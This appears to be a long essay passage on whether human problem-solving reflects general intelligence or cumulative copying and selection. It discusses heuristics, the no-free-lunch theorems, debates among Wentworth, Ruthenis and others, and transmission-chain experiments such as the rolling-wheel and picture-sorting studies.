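In a maze, the walls are the constraints. A searcher can ignore them and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough estimate of how far away each square is, then explore the squares that seem closest first. A*, a standard computer method for finding routes, can use the same estimate. It adds the distance each partial route has already covered to the straight-line distance remaining, then extends the route with the lowest total. Walls can lengthen a route but never shorten it, so the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A* finds the shortest route.

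Guidance can greatly reduce the number of squares a searcher has to visit. Suppose a grid has no walls and the exit is 20 steps due east. A searcher who doesn't know the direction spreads out evenly and may have to visit every square within 20 steps. A guided searcher compares the neighbouring squares at each step, moves to the one nearest the exit, and gets there in 20 steps.

| Dimensions of the grid | Squares within 20 steps | Comparisons a guided searcher makes |
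|---|---|---|
| 2 | 841 | 80 |
| 3 | 11,521 | 120 |
| 10 | 4.4 billion | 400 |

Like the clicks in Simon's safe, the straight-line distance to the exit helps the searcher choose what to try next, but it comes from the searcher's knowledge of geometry rather than from the lock. Walls make it less reliable. If the exit is just behind the entrance wall and the only corridor leads far away before turning back, a searcher who follows the estimate will enter one dead end after another.

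Wentworth's searchers also divide problems into subproblems. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for good routes to Sacramento or Portland and continue from there. If the journey has ten stages with a choice of ten towns at each, there are ten billion complete routes. But the best way to reach a town doesn't depend on where the driver goes afterwards, so the driver can work forward one stage at a time and compare only 920 stretches of road.

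Wentworth's case for generality is that the same trick, relaxation, works for mazes, shopping and much else. Each heuristic may be specific to an environment, but it usually serves many goals there. For example, someone short of time can start with the calendar when planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. So a mind could combine specialised heuristics with a general way of producing them, and relaxation is one such way.

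This doesn't prove that people invent their heuristics by ignoring constraints. They also have to know which constraints to ignore. An engineer who ignores gravity will find bridge design easy but learn nothing from it. The shopper knows from experience that time is the tightest constraint, and an apprentice engineer knows about gravity and loads partly because a teacher explained them.

### Finding the variables that matter

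Controlled experiments are one way to find out what matters in an unfamiliar problem. The early scientists in *Science in a High-Dimensional World* start by standardising the sled and the slope. If the speed still varies, something they haven't fixed must be affecting it, so they look for differences between the runs and fix those too. Once the speed is the same every time, no variation is left for other factors to explain.

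The moon might still affect the sled indirectly, say by changing the dampness of the track. But if the scientists keep the dampness fixed, the moon makes no further difference. Wentworth describes variables like dampness as mediating the influence of everything else. He expresses this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the scientists can predict the speed perfectly, no other variable can give them any information about it. If they can predict it to within 1%, all other variables together can affect only that last 1%.

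Experimenters can find the important variables quickly by varying half of the possible causes together and holding the others fixed. If the speed changes, at least one important variable is in the half they varied, and they can divide that half again. About 30 tests isolate one variable in a billion, so about 360 isolate twelve. Without prior knowledge, nobody could reliably use many fewer yes-or-no tests, because there are 2 × 10⁹⁹ ways to choose twelve variables from a billion, and it takes about 330 yes-or-no answers to distinguish that many possibilities.

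A good procedure can replace very many good guesses. The halving works only if few variables matter, their effects don't cancel out, and the experimenters can vary them at will. The experimenters must also think of the right variables. They might miss air pressure, to use Wentworth's example, which would be roughly the same in all their runs. Repeating the experiment elsewhere may expose a hidden variable. A scattered population has an advantage over a single clever scientist here, because its members work under different conditions without planning to.

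Wentworth thinks this hunt for variables is most of what makes science effective. In his example, one biologist tests whether a chosen compound helps yeast grow, while another asks why apparently identical yeast cultures grow so differently. The second checks the position of the dishes, mutations, viruses and much else, and eventually finds that starting with cells of the same age removes most of the variation. A reviewer of the essay replied that most medical research tests one treatment for one condition, and that doctors can use the result without knowing every other factor. That limits Wentworth's claim about which research is useful, but it doesn't explain how researchers chose the treatment to test.

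### The dispute about simulated annealing

A reader of Wentworth's essay on high-dimensional optimization argued that careful reasoning is just a refined kind of random trial, comparing it to simulated annealing, a computer method named after the slow cooling of metal. The program makes random changes and keeps every improvement. It also keeps some changes for the worse, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the size of the loss and T is a "temperature" that falls over time. A change that loses five points has a 61% chance of being kept at a temperature of 10, but only 0.7% at a temperature of 1. The program therefore explores widely at first and later keeps few changes that make things worse.

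The reader thought that engineers, cooks and people looking for a partner all do roughly what annealing does, experimenting freely at first and later sticking with what has worked. Wentworth replied that annealing does not help the searcher choose a direction. In a space with a thousand dimensions, the temperature determines how readily the searcher accepts a bad step, but the step is still random.

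He gave the example of his girlfriend, who used to try hobbies at random. Together they listed what she had liked and disliked about them and turned the list into criteria, such as getting exercise or making something to show her friends. They then thought of broad classes of activity that met a criterion, such as sports or art. The criteria let her skip hobbies that were unlikely to suit her.

The reader asked where the criteria had come from. People must at some point choose from whatever happens to occur to them, so planning might only move the randomness up a level. Wentworth accepted most of this description but argued that a search for constraints can also be guided, without an endless series of levels, because the search for solutions and the search for constraints narrow each other. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem can look for counterexamples to a strategy, and a partial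 proof shows where any counterexample would have to be. In a maze, an unbroken line of walls rules out every route that would cross it, and an open path rules out any unbroken line of walls across it.

Wentworth's account better describes how people reason. Rejecting a random change rules out one candidate, whereas finding a wall across the maze rules out all the routes beyond it. He conceded that annealing works well for problems such as chip design, where a computer can test huge numbers of candidates quickly and accurately, but people can't test that many. However, another reader pointed out that a process produced by annealing need not itself use annealing, so blind trial and error could have given people their methods of reasoning even if those methods are no longer blind.

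### Judging ideas without trying them

In a 2025 essay, Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, described three ingredients of open-ended progress: generating new possibilities, selecting the better ones, and accumulating successes that later possibilities can build on. Evolution and science both have all three, so the list alone doesn't separate intelligence from trial and error. Byrnes's distinction between two ways of selecting is more useful. People can judge an idea by experiment, which means trying it to see what happens, or by discernment, which means recognising from what they already understand that the idea is good or bad.

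Evolution cannot screen out bad mutations before testing them, even those that wreck an essential protein. Byrnes argued that evolution can work without such discernment only where enormous numbers of trials are possible. A millilitre of dense bacterial culture can hold a billion cells, each a test of its own genes, but engineers cannot build a billion bridges to test their designs.

Suppose one random bridge design in a thousand is sound, and an engineer reviewing the designs rejects 99% of the bad ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of a thousand designs, about ten bad ones and 0.9 sound ones pass, so a design that gets built has about a one in twelve chance of being sound. Someone who counted only finished bridges would think the engineer's ideas were about 80 times better than chance, even though the designs were random.

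This complicates Wentworth's inference, which attributes success to how people generate ideas. People might succeed with fairly blind ideas if they are good at rejecting the bad ones. But this does little to support the rival view, because someone who can recognise a bad bridge before building it has the foresight that the rival view's proponents deny. There is also a limit to how much good judgment can make up for blind guessing. A person who had a new idea every second would have about 30 million in a year, or about 2²⁵. If good designs are much rarer than one in 30 million, the person needs better ideas or has to build good designs up from partial successes.

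### What no free lunch rules out

People's guesses may be better than chance even if the ability that produces them isn't general. Some writers argue that general ability is mathematically impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a fisherman has four hook shapes, each of which either works or fails, so there are 16 possible patterns of results. He tries two shapes and both work. Four of the 16 patterns fit these results, and the third shape works in two of them. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, the third shape still has a 50% chance of working, so he has learned nothing about the remaining hooks, however similar the shapes are.

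Real hooks are not like this, and Wolpert never suggested that they were. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explained that performance depends on how well a method is aligned with the problems it meets. We can write a method's average performance as

Σ P(f) A(f),

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f and A(f) is how well the method does on it. If every problem is equally likely, all methods have the same average. If some problems are commoner, a method can beat chance by doing well on those and badly on the others. But Wolpert warned that an uneven mixture of problems does not by itself justify any particular method, which still has to suit the problems that are common.

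Wolpert applied the same reasoning to science. One scientist chooses the method that best predicts data held back from it, while another deliberately chooses the method that predicts the data worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two do equally well. Almost everyone would still prefer the first scientist's approach, and Wolpert observed that nobody disputes the assumption behind this preference, although nobody has managed to formalise it.

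The theorems therefore rule out a method that beats chance on every problem, but they allow one that works on nearly every problem people will ever meet. In the sled example, 30 yes-or-no variables allow 2 to the power of about a billion possible yes-or-no rules, of which at most about 2 to the power of 4,122 depend on twelve variables or fewer. Someone who always assumed that twelve variables or fewer determine the outcome would fail on almost all possible problems, but could do very well in a world like Wentworth's.

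*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) develops this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. It shows that there is a free lunch if simpler problems are more likely, and that some algorithms have very good properties on all structured classification problems. However, these algorithms are computable only in the limit, so nobody could run one to completion. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) argues more practically that real learning problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks have built-in biases that suit it. Wolpert objects that arguments from simplicity merely assume a particular mixture of problems. He is right, but the world may satisfy that assumption.

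### One broad ability or many narrow ones

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, used the theorem in arguing against generality in both people and machines. They argued that humans are specialised for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program that beats him isn't particularly difficult to write. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have little time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

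Solving only a tiny fraction of possible problems doesn't count against people's general intelligence if that fraction includes most of the problems that arise. Chess also seems a poor example of specialisation, since our ancestors didn't survive by playing it and evolution cannot have prepared us for it. Carlsen's defeats show that the upper limit of human ability at chess is low, but he still chooses moves far better than chance.

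Specialised assumptions could still explain a lot of human success. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued that the mind contains many separate mechanisms for particular kinds of problem, and Gerd Gigerenzer has described an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules. Instincts about how objects fall, where animals hide and who can be trusted would each beat chance in their own field, and would also help with new problems that resembled old ones. To show a more general ability, we need successes that we would not expect from a plausible set of such instincts.

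*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that humans have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales without special instincts for either. This is strong evidence against the idea that each human skill needs its own evolved instinct. But these feats took generations of metalworkers, shipbuilders and engineers, so they show that humanity as a whole is versatile without showing how versatile each person is.

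People may have something between one broad ability and many narrow ones. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a module for acquiring skills, which produces specialised modules for particular fields. Wentworth's general source of heuristics is a similar idea. He argued that we should expect one to evolve because selection tends to favour compact designs. A creature that faces many different problems can manage with a few general mechanisms instead of many specialised ones. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how varied our ancestors' problems were, and it explains little about mechanisms that people learn after birth.

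### Is there a threshold?

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, made a much stronger claim, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compared it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which a computing system also either has or lacks. People can build abstractions for anything from particles to markets, and Ruthenis inferred that they can in principle understand any system, using pen and paper when their memory is too small. He described general intelligence as a "heuristics generator" that quickly finds good rules for a new environment without much trial and error.

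In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis asked readers to imagine someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules, has an hour to think, and then plays against a machine that moves at random. He expected the person to win easily. The player could see from the rules alone that the centre is a good square, since it lies on four of the eight winning lines, whereas a corner lies on three and the middle of an edge on two. An animal, by contrast, learns whether a new fruit is good by eating it.

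One reader of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* replied that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Even Rule 110, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours, can carry out any computation. The reader suggested that if intelligence is similar, many animals may have crossed the threshold long ago, and humans may have become more capable because language let them accumulate better concepts. Ruthenis answered that general intelligence requires not only Turing-completeness but also a planning method that can use a new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. The reader thought that animals probably have such methods too, and that an animal without language can't show what it would do with the rules of a game.

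Others doubted the threshold because of how people perform. One reader observed that conscious reasoning, the flexible part of the mind, can reliably follow only tens of steps. Another saw a wide range of ability among minds, whereas Ruthenis's theory seemed to require a sharp divide. A third accepted the threshold but thought humans had barely crossed it, since an aeronautical engineer needs years of education. Ruthenis allowed for some of this by saying that a general mind can have little computing power, poor skills or strong instincts that override it. That makes his theory harder to test, because a weak general intelligence would behave almost exactly like a good collection of heuristics.

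The analogy with computing seems to be weak support for a claim about people, because a Turing-complete system may still take impractically long to find a useful answer. The tic-tac-toe example is better evidence because the player succeeds without practice, though the player does have a lifetime of experience with turns, lines and blocking an opponent. Wentworth's conclusion doesn't depend on whether general intelligence comes in degrees or all at once, because people could have "at least some" of it either way.

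### Where the generator came from

In a 1960 paper on creative thought, Donald Campbell accepted that people have shortcuts and seldom try things completely blindly. But he argued that every shortcut contains knowledge about the world, and that this knowledge must have come originally from blind variation and selection. For example, eyes let an animal explore a path without walking it, and evolution produced eyes from blind mutations. In a similar way, thinking lets people test an action without performing it. Campbell added that the shortcuts still involve blind variation at some level, so a person who thinks through a problem is trying out ideas internally.

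The first part of this argument changes where the intelligence comes from, but it doesn't refute the inference. If selection has already given people good shortcuts, their guesses today are better than chance, as Wentworth says. Campbell explains how they became better. He also explains why human assumptions fit the world, an explanation that the no-free-lunch theorems require.

His claim about what happens inside a shortcut is a more serious challenge, because it implies that people guess blindly whenever they go beyond what they or their ancestors have learned. Their way of generating guesses would then help with new problems only where those problems resemble old ones. If true, this would undermine the inference to general intelligence, but the phrase "at some level" makes the claim hard to test. Someone who uses relaxation may choose at random which constraint to drop and still search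 far more efficiently than someone who chooses whole solutions at random. The practical question is how many blind choices remain once the person has used everything already known.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes attributes much of the thinking behind people's guesses to culture. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argued that people learn from one another how to think as well as what to think. Her clearest example is reading. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved genes specifically for reading, yet learning to read changes the brain and gives people a new mental ability. Heyes proposed that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds develop in much the same way, through social experience, and that cultural selection has shaped these "gadgets" over generations.

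Heyes's theory conflicts with the idea that evolution gave each person a complete set of reasoning abilities at birth, but it still allows for general ability in individuals. She thinks babies inherit powerful general processes for learning, memory and control of attention, along with a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and use these to acquire the gadgets. Relaxation and controlled experiment could be gadgets too. A student who learns to vary one thing at a time in a chemistry class can use the method to find out why a car won't start, without a mechanic to copy.

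Heyes therefore attributes much of intelligence to culture rather than genes, but the student with the car still has that intelligence. If a culture has accumulated enough widely applicable gadgets, its members may solve new kinds of problem alone and in few tries. Such a success would show that the person has general intelligence in the sense that matters for Wentworth's inference, but not whether they were born with it or learned it from other people.

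## Experiments on groups that copy and improve

Psychologists can study cumulative selection in a laboratory, where they decide who may copy whom, count every try, and ask people afterwards what they understood. The usual method is a transmission chain, in which one person works on a task, the next person sees the results and carries on from there, and each person counts as a generation. If the results get better while nobody's understanding does, then people can improve something without understanding it.

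### A wheel on a track

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi ran the best-known experiment of this kind with students in Lille. The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions. Every student had five tries and passed the last two wheels, with their speeds, to the next student. There were 14 chains of five students, so each chain made 25 tries.

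The speed of such a wheel depends on two properties, its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Placing the weights closer to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. The wheel also accelerates faster at the start if its centre of mass begins above the axle and towards the downhill side. These two aims conflict a little, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

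Students' average wheel speed on their last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel travelled at about 154 metres an hour, so after four handovers students had made up roughly 70% of the difference between the first generation's average and the maximum.

After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Someone guessing among the three answers would get 3.3 right on average. The first generation averaged 4.6 and the fifth averaged 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved even though the wheels had improved a good deal.

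In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next one to read. The wheels got faster at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass, 32 received one that covered a single property, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who had read only about inertia built compact, balanced wheels, and ended up knowing more about inertia and less about the centre of mass. Those who had read only about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. With two properties, the gain and the loss cancelled out. Derex and his co-authors doubted that this would happen in a technology with many dimensions, where a theory about one feature could distract people from all the others.

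The improvement from one generation to the next therefore seems to have come mostly from selection. But intuition also guided the students' designs. Their wheels tended to have the centre of mass either at the axle or in the upper right quarter, where the fast designs are, and Derex and his co-authors thought this had probably sped up the improvement. They couldn't tell whether these intuitions came from instinct, experience with similar objects, or school.

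### Whether understanding rose after all

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, came across the Lille paper while he and his colleagues were writing an article that argued the opposite, that cumulative technology depends heavily on people's ability to understand the physical world. They call this ability technical reasoning. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the Lyon team's account, describes a possible flaw in the test. "No difference" was never the right answer to any of the ten questions, so students who assumed that all three answers were equally common might have picked it about a third of the time and been wrong each time.

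The Lyon team built their own wheel, with a steel axle in place of the wooden one, and wrote two new tests of 24 questions. Each question had four possible answers, none of them "no difference". They also tested a control group who had never used the wheel. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reported that this time understanding rose along with speed. They concluded that reasoning helps people to acquire, understand and improve techniques, and that this reasoning draws on other people's work.

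The flaw they found is real, but it may not explain the whole disagreement. If an answer attracts people regardless of what they know, a small rise in understanding is harder to detect, but a large one should still have shown up. The longer tests probably mattered too, because ten questions give only a rough measure of understanding.

A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports that speed rose by about 0.87 metres an hour with each try, or about 21 metres an hour over a whole chain. The team measured understanding in two ways. Scores on the Lille questions rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. The team also marked people's written theories from 0 to 4. These marks rose by about 0.4 points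 per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

It now looks as if people in these chains do learn something, but that doesn't show that their learning made the wheels faster. Someone who inherits two fast wheels and their speeds can work out from them that the weights belong near the axle. That person would then write a better theory than the first person in the chain, who had no earlier wheels to look at. Understanding would therefore rise with speed even if it did nothing to make the wheels faster. In Gothenburg, people also inherited theories, so later people had better ones to copy.

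The Lyon group's follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, bears more directly on this. It gave participants only part of the information about earlier wheels, or a degraded version of it. The wheels still got faster, understanding rose, and the designs became more alike over the generations. If people had just copied and kept whatever worked, the poor information should have slowed them down or made their designs more varied. The results therefore suggest that people filled in the gaps by reasoning, which would be the generator's role. The task may also have been easy enough for them to rediscover good designs by trial and error.

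Both camps may have drawn too sharp a line between copying and reasoning. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* reviews research on tool use and argues that people need some causal understanding even to copy how someone else uses a tool. A recent brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others*, found that the brain areas involved in technical reasoning are active when people watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex replied to Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud that their earlier article had neglected the time and energy people would need to acquire these skills without learning from others. That is surely right, but it concerns effort rather than ability, since a person might be able to work out how to make a canoe and still save a lot of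 time and energy by asking someone who knows.

### Taking the physics away

To find out what reasoning contributes, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied how much of it people could do. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning* reports their two online experiments, which used a simulation of the wheel and involved 900 people. As before, each chain had five people with five tries each. One group saw the wheel and watched it roll. Another group saw only four abstract sliders that followed the wheel's physics, so the same settings earned the same money. The third group had identical sliders with the payoffs shuffled at random. Each setting always paid the same amount, but knowing a good setting didn't help people find a better one.

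Payoffs ran from 0 to 40 pence per try, and they rose over the generations in every group.

| What people worked with | Rise per generation, first experiment | Rise per generation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders with shuffled payoffs | 1.29 pence | 0.97 pence |
| Sliders that obeyed the wheel's physics | 1.61 pence | 1.01 pence |
| The visible wheel | 1.23 pence | 0.74 pence |

People with shuffled payoffs had no pattern to understand, so they could not find a better setting by reasoning, and their improvement came entirely from the selection step. This is the clearest evidence that a chain of people can improve something that none of them understands.

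However, this kind of improvement soon nearly stops. When payoffs are random, the chance that the nth setting tried beats all the earlier ones is 1/n. On average, the first 25 different settings produce about 3.8 new bests, counting the first setting, and the next 25 produce only 0.7. The shuffled sliders resemble Simon's silent safe more than his clicking one, because people can keep their best result but can't build on it. A society that relied on this process would improve quickly at first and then hardly at all.

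Slider users whose payoffs followed the physics earned about 11 pence more per try than those with shuffled payoffs. Part of that advantage was luck, because beginners liked symmetrical settings, and in the first experiment a balanced wheel always rolled and earned 22.6 pence on average, while an unbalanced one rolled only 32% of the time and earned 8.4. For the second experiment, Saral and colleagues made one weight twice as heavy as the others and paid people for the *slowest* wheel that still reached the end of the track, so that symmetry no longer helped. The advantage fell to about 3.9 pence. People with shuffled payoffs also gained about 3.9 pence over four handovers, so being able to find a pattern was worth roughly as much as four generations of copying.

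The advantage appeared mainly in the first three generations of the second experiment. After that, the best settings were close to ones where the wheel didn't roll at all, so a vague idea of what worked was no longer enough. Saral and colleagues think that reasoning helps most when people have little idea what a good solution looks like, and that later progress depends more on keeping lucky changes. If that is right in general, the generator matters most early in a technology's development.

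Seeing the wheel made no measurable difference to earnings. People who knew it was a wheel started with more sensible designs, but by the end of the chains, people with bare sliders were searching the same part of the design space. Neither evolution nor school could have prepared them for the sliders, yet they picked up the pattern from a few payoffs. Although the team set out to show how much copying can do without a general ability, this result is modest evidence for one.

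### How small a problem the wheel is

The wheel has only four dimensions, each with 12 possible values, and its speed depends on only two properties. One person trying one wheel a second could test all 20,736 possible wheels in under six hours. Working solutions are common, since nearly a third of the unbalanced wheels in Saral's simulation rolled. The best of 25 wheels picked at random would, on average, be in the top 4% of all wheels.

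Blind picking would reach the top 4% in 25 tries on average, however large the space was, but in most large spaces the top 4% is worthless. Far fewer than 4% of random arrangements of wood and string would shoot arrows. Wentworth's argument is about problems where working solutions are extremely rare. The wheel isn't such a problem, so the wheel experiment can't show that copying and selection would solve one without good guesses.

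Derex and his co-authors saw the wheel's simplicity as an advantage. They argued that if university students can't understand a device with two relevant properties, people are even less likely to understand a bow, which has many more. This is a good argument about understanding, but it doesn't show that selection can improve the bow as easily as it improved the wheel, because extra properties make a device harder to improve by search as well as harder to understand. Högberg and colleagues went further and denied that the wheel can stand in for prehistoric technology. Participants moved sliders on a screen and had no chance to invent anything, and some didn't at first notice the real wheel in front of them.

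*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* used a much larger space of solutions. Participants divided up to 16 nutrients among nine virtual plants. The nutrients came in three kinds at different prices, so there were billions of arrangements. Each chain had four generations of three people. The best arrangement was simply one unit of the cheapest nutrient for every plant. In some chains the plants were all grey, and in others each flower shape had its own colour, which made certain arrangements more pleasing. Appealing but inefficient arrangements persisted and held back improvement.

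The problem had billions of possible arrangements, but it was easy for someone who thought about it, since "one cheap unit each" is among the first things a thrifty gardener would test. People found it hard because their taste led them to keep the wrong arrangements. Random noise in the scores must have made this worse by hiding how much a pretty arrangement lowered the score. Selection improves a technique only if people select for performance, and the rival view has to assume that they mostly do.

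### Sorting pictures

An experiment on sorting gives a better idea of what happens when good solutions are rare. For *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues recruited 3,450 people online and divided them into 20 populations. Each person saw six pictures in a row and had to put them into a hidden order. They could choose any two pictures to compare, and the pictures swapped places if they were in the wrong order. People earned more if they used fewer comparisons.

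They had to find a sorting procedure, and two were far more common than the rest. One was selection sort, which compares the picture in the first place with each later one, then does the same for the second place, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons. The other was gnome sort, which compares neighbours along the row. When two pictures swap, the sorter follows the moved picture back until it stops swapping, then returns to where the backward moves began. Gnome sort can take as few as five comparisons if the pictures are nearly in order, but the sorter has to remember a place in the row and choose each step based on the result of the last one.

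The first generation of each population, 150 people in all, worked without help. Only 66 of them used a procedure that the researchers could identify. Twenty of the 150, or 13%, found gnome sort.

From the second generation on, each population had 15 people per generation, and each newcomer could learn from up to three people in the previous generation. In ten populations, newcomers could see earlier participants' scores and choose whom to learn from, while in the other ten they couldn't see the scores. After 12 generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations that couldn't see scores. Gnome sort dominated eight of the ten that could, and by the last two generations more than half of their members used it. Average scores in the last four generations were 0.51 with scores visible and 0.43 without, compared with 0.33 for people working unaided.

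Gnome sort was hard to learn. Of the people who learned from a high scorer, 65% did not become high scorers. A procedure that most pupils fail to learn should die out unless many pupils seek out the few people who know it. If 13% of a generation uses gnome sort, a newcomer who watches one person at random has a 13% chance of seeing it. Newcomers in this experiment could see the scores of eight people before choosing whom to watch. The chance that at least one of the eight uses gnome sort is about 68%, and the newcomer can identify that person by their score.

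Individual discovery and choosing whom to copy were both necessary here. A minority of people discovered gnome sort, in about a dozen rounds of sorting. They did far better than chance, since nobody arrives at a conditional procedure like that by comparing pictures at random. Choosing whom to copy had no part in the discovery, but it kept gnome sort from being lost and spread it to others. A larger group was also more likely to include a discoverer. One person in 7.5 found gnome sort, so a group of 15 has an 88% chance of containing at least one discoverer, compared with 35% for a group of three.

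Levin Brinkmann and colleagues extended this design by having a machine make the discovery. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) names three conditions for a machine's strategy to become part of human culture. People must be unlikely to find it unaided, able to learn it, and better off for using it. When a strategy met all three, people passed it down the generations long after the machine had left. In an earlier planning experiment, an algorithm's solutions had helped only the people who came immediately after it, perhaps because the solutions went against people's habits. In both experiments, the machine generated the strategies and people selected which to keep.

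### The same time spent alone

A chain of five people gets five times as much practice as one person, so it might do better for that reason alone. Thompson and colleagues checked this by giving some people 52 rounds of sorting alone, as many as four generations would have had. These people did worse than the populations that could choose whom to copy, but better than those that couldn't choose.

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, compared chains and groups with people who learned alone, either in one long session or in several sessions that added up to the same total time. Learning alone over several sessions gave the best results. Lone learners don't have to spend time working out what someone else did, and they don't repeat work that someone else is already doing. Breaks between sessions also reduce fatigue and boredom.

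This result weakens many earlier chain experiments as evidence for the power of culture. If one person could have made the same improvement in the same total time, the chain has only divided the work. Outside the laboratory, a technique that took two thousand years to develop needed a chain, however clever the people in it were, because nobody lives that long. The chain experiments can show that people build on each other's work, but most of their tasks are too short to show a population achieving something that no individual could.

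### More people and more contact

Both sides of the argument expect larger populations to do better. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, gives the usual reasons: a larger population produces more variations, offers more people to learn from, and is less likely to lose a skill by accident. How the members are connected also matters, because it determines what each can see.

In 2013 Derex and another team used a computer game to test the effect of group size. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 men learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then had 15 rounds to make either one and look at what others in their group had made. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills going. A group of 16 makes eight times as many tries as a group of two, but if the tries are blind, that is enough to settle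 only three more yes-or-no choices. The larger groups were better at keeping the net for a different reason, which is that 16 people are much less likely than two to all forget it or all give it up. Selection and storage explain these results without a better generator of tries.

Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and two colleagues varied the number of people each learner could copy. In their first experiment, published in 2014, people had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Performance improved steadily over ten generations when people could learn from five members of the previous generation, but not when they could learn from only one. In the second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie complicated knots, and the skill decayed faster when each learner had a single teacher. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers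 outperformed everyone with one.

That is a very large effect for a psychology experiment. The learners with five teachers seem to have combined techniques from several of them, as MacKay's calculation for genes would predict. But someone has to decide which techniques from different teachers go together, and a person who does that well is contributing more than a copier. The experiment didn't compare the quality of the learners' combinations with that of random ones, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from their choices.

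The effect hasn't always appeared. In a 2019 study by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, 543 people made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Those who saw more planes had access to better ones, as theory predicts, but flight distances rose over the generations only for people who had seen one person's planes. They improved about as much as people who practised alone. The researchers suspected that four planes were too much to remember, so people failed to pick out the best one. An earlier paper-plane study by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen also found no benefit from seeing more people's work. So a larger population offers its members better things to copy, but they may not be able to use them, especially if what makes a design good is hard to see.

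Too much contact can also harm a group's results. In an experiment that Derex and Boyd published in 2016, groups combined ingredients to make a remedy for a virus, and some discoveries made others possible. There was more than one line of work to pursue, but in fully connected groups, where everyone saw everyone else's results, most people soon copied the early leader, so the group pursued only the nearest one. Partially connected groups of the same size kept several lines going, and when people combined these, they produced complex remedies that no fully connected group found.

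The last result is relevant to the third explanation of human success, that the group itself has general intelligence. A partially connected group found remedies that neither its members nor a better-connected group could find, and nobody had planned this. But the advantage came from keeping more variety for selection to work on, and nothing in the result suggests that the groups' new attempts were better than those of their members. The third explanation needs evidence that they are better, and nobody has yet measured this directly. The link between population size and technology in prehistory is a separate and more disputed question.

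### Children and apes

Comparing children with apes is another way to separate reasoning from copying. If people succeed because each person reasons better than other animals, children should do better than apes at solving physical problems alone. If people succeed mainly because they learn from each other, children should do better mostly when they have someone to learn from.

In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, judging quantities and choosing a suitable tool. Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of these right, and orangutans about 59%. Other tests were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or using someone's gesture to find a reward. Children got about 74% of these right, and both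 ape species got between 33% and 36%.

Human toddlers reason about objects no better than chimpanzees do but are far better at learning from others, which seems to support the rival view strongly. However, the test shows which ability humans develop first, and that may be a poor guide to which one matters most in adults. The children were two and a half, while many of the apes were adolescents or adults. Children that young have years of mental growth ahead, and no adult chimpanzee can do what an ordinary ten-year-old can do with numbers or machines. Some of that growth comes from teaching, as Heyes would stress, and some may come from a brain that is still maturing.

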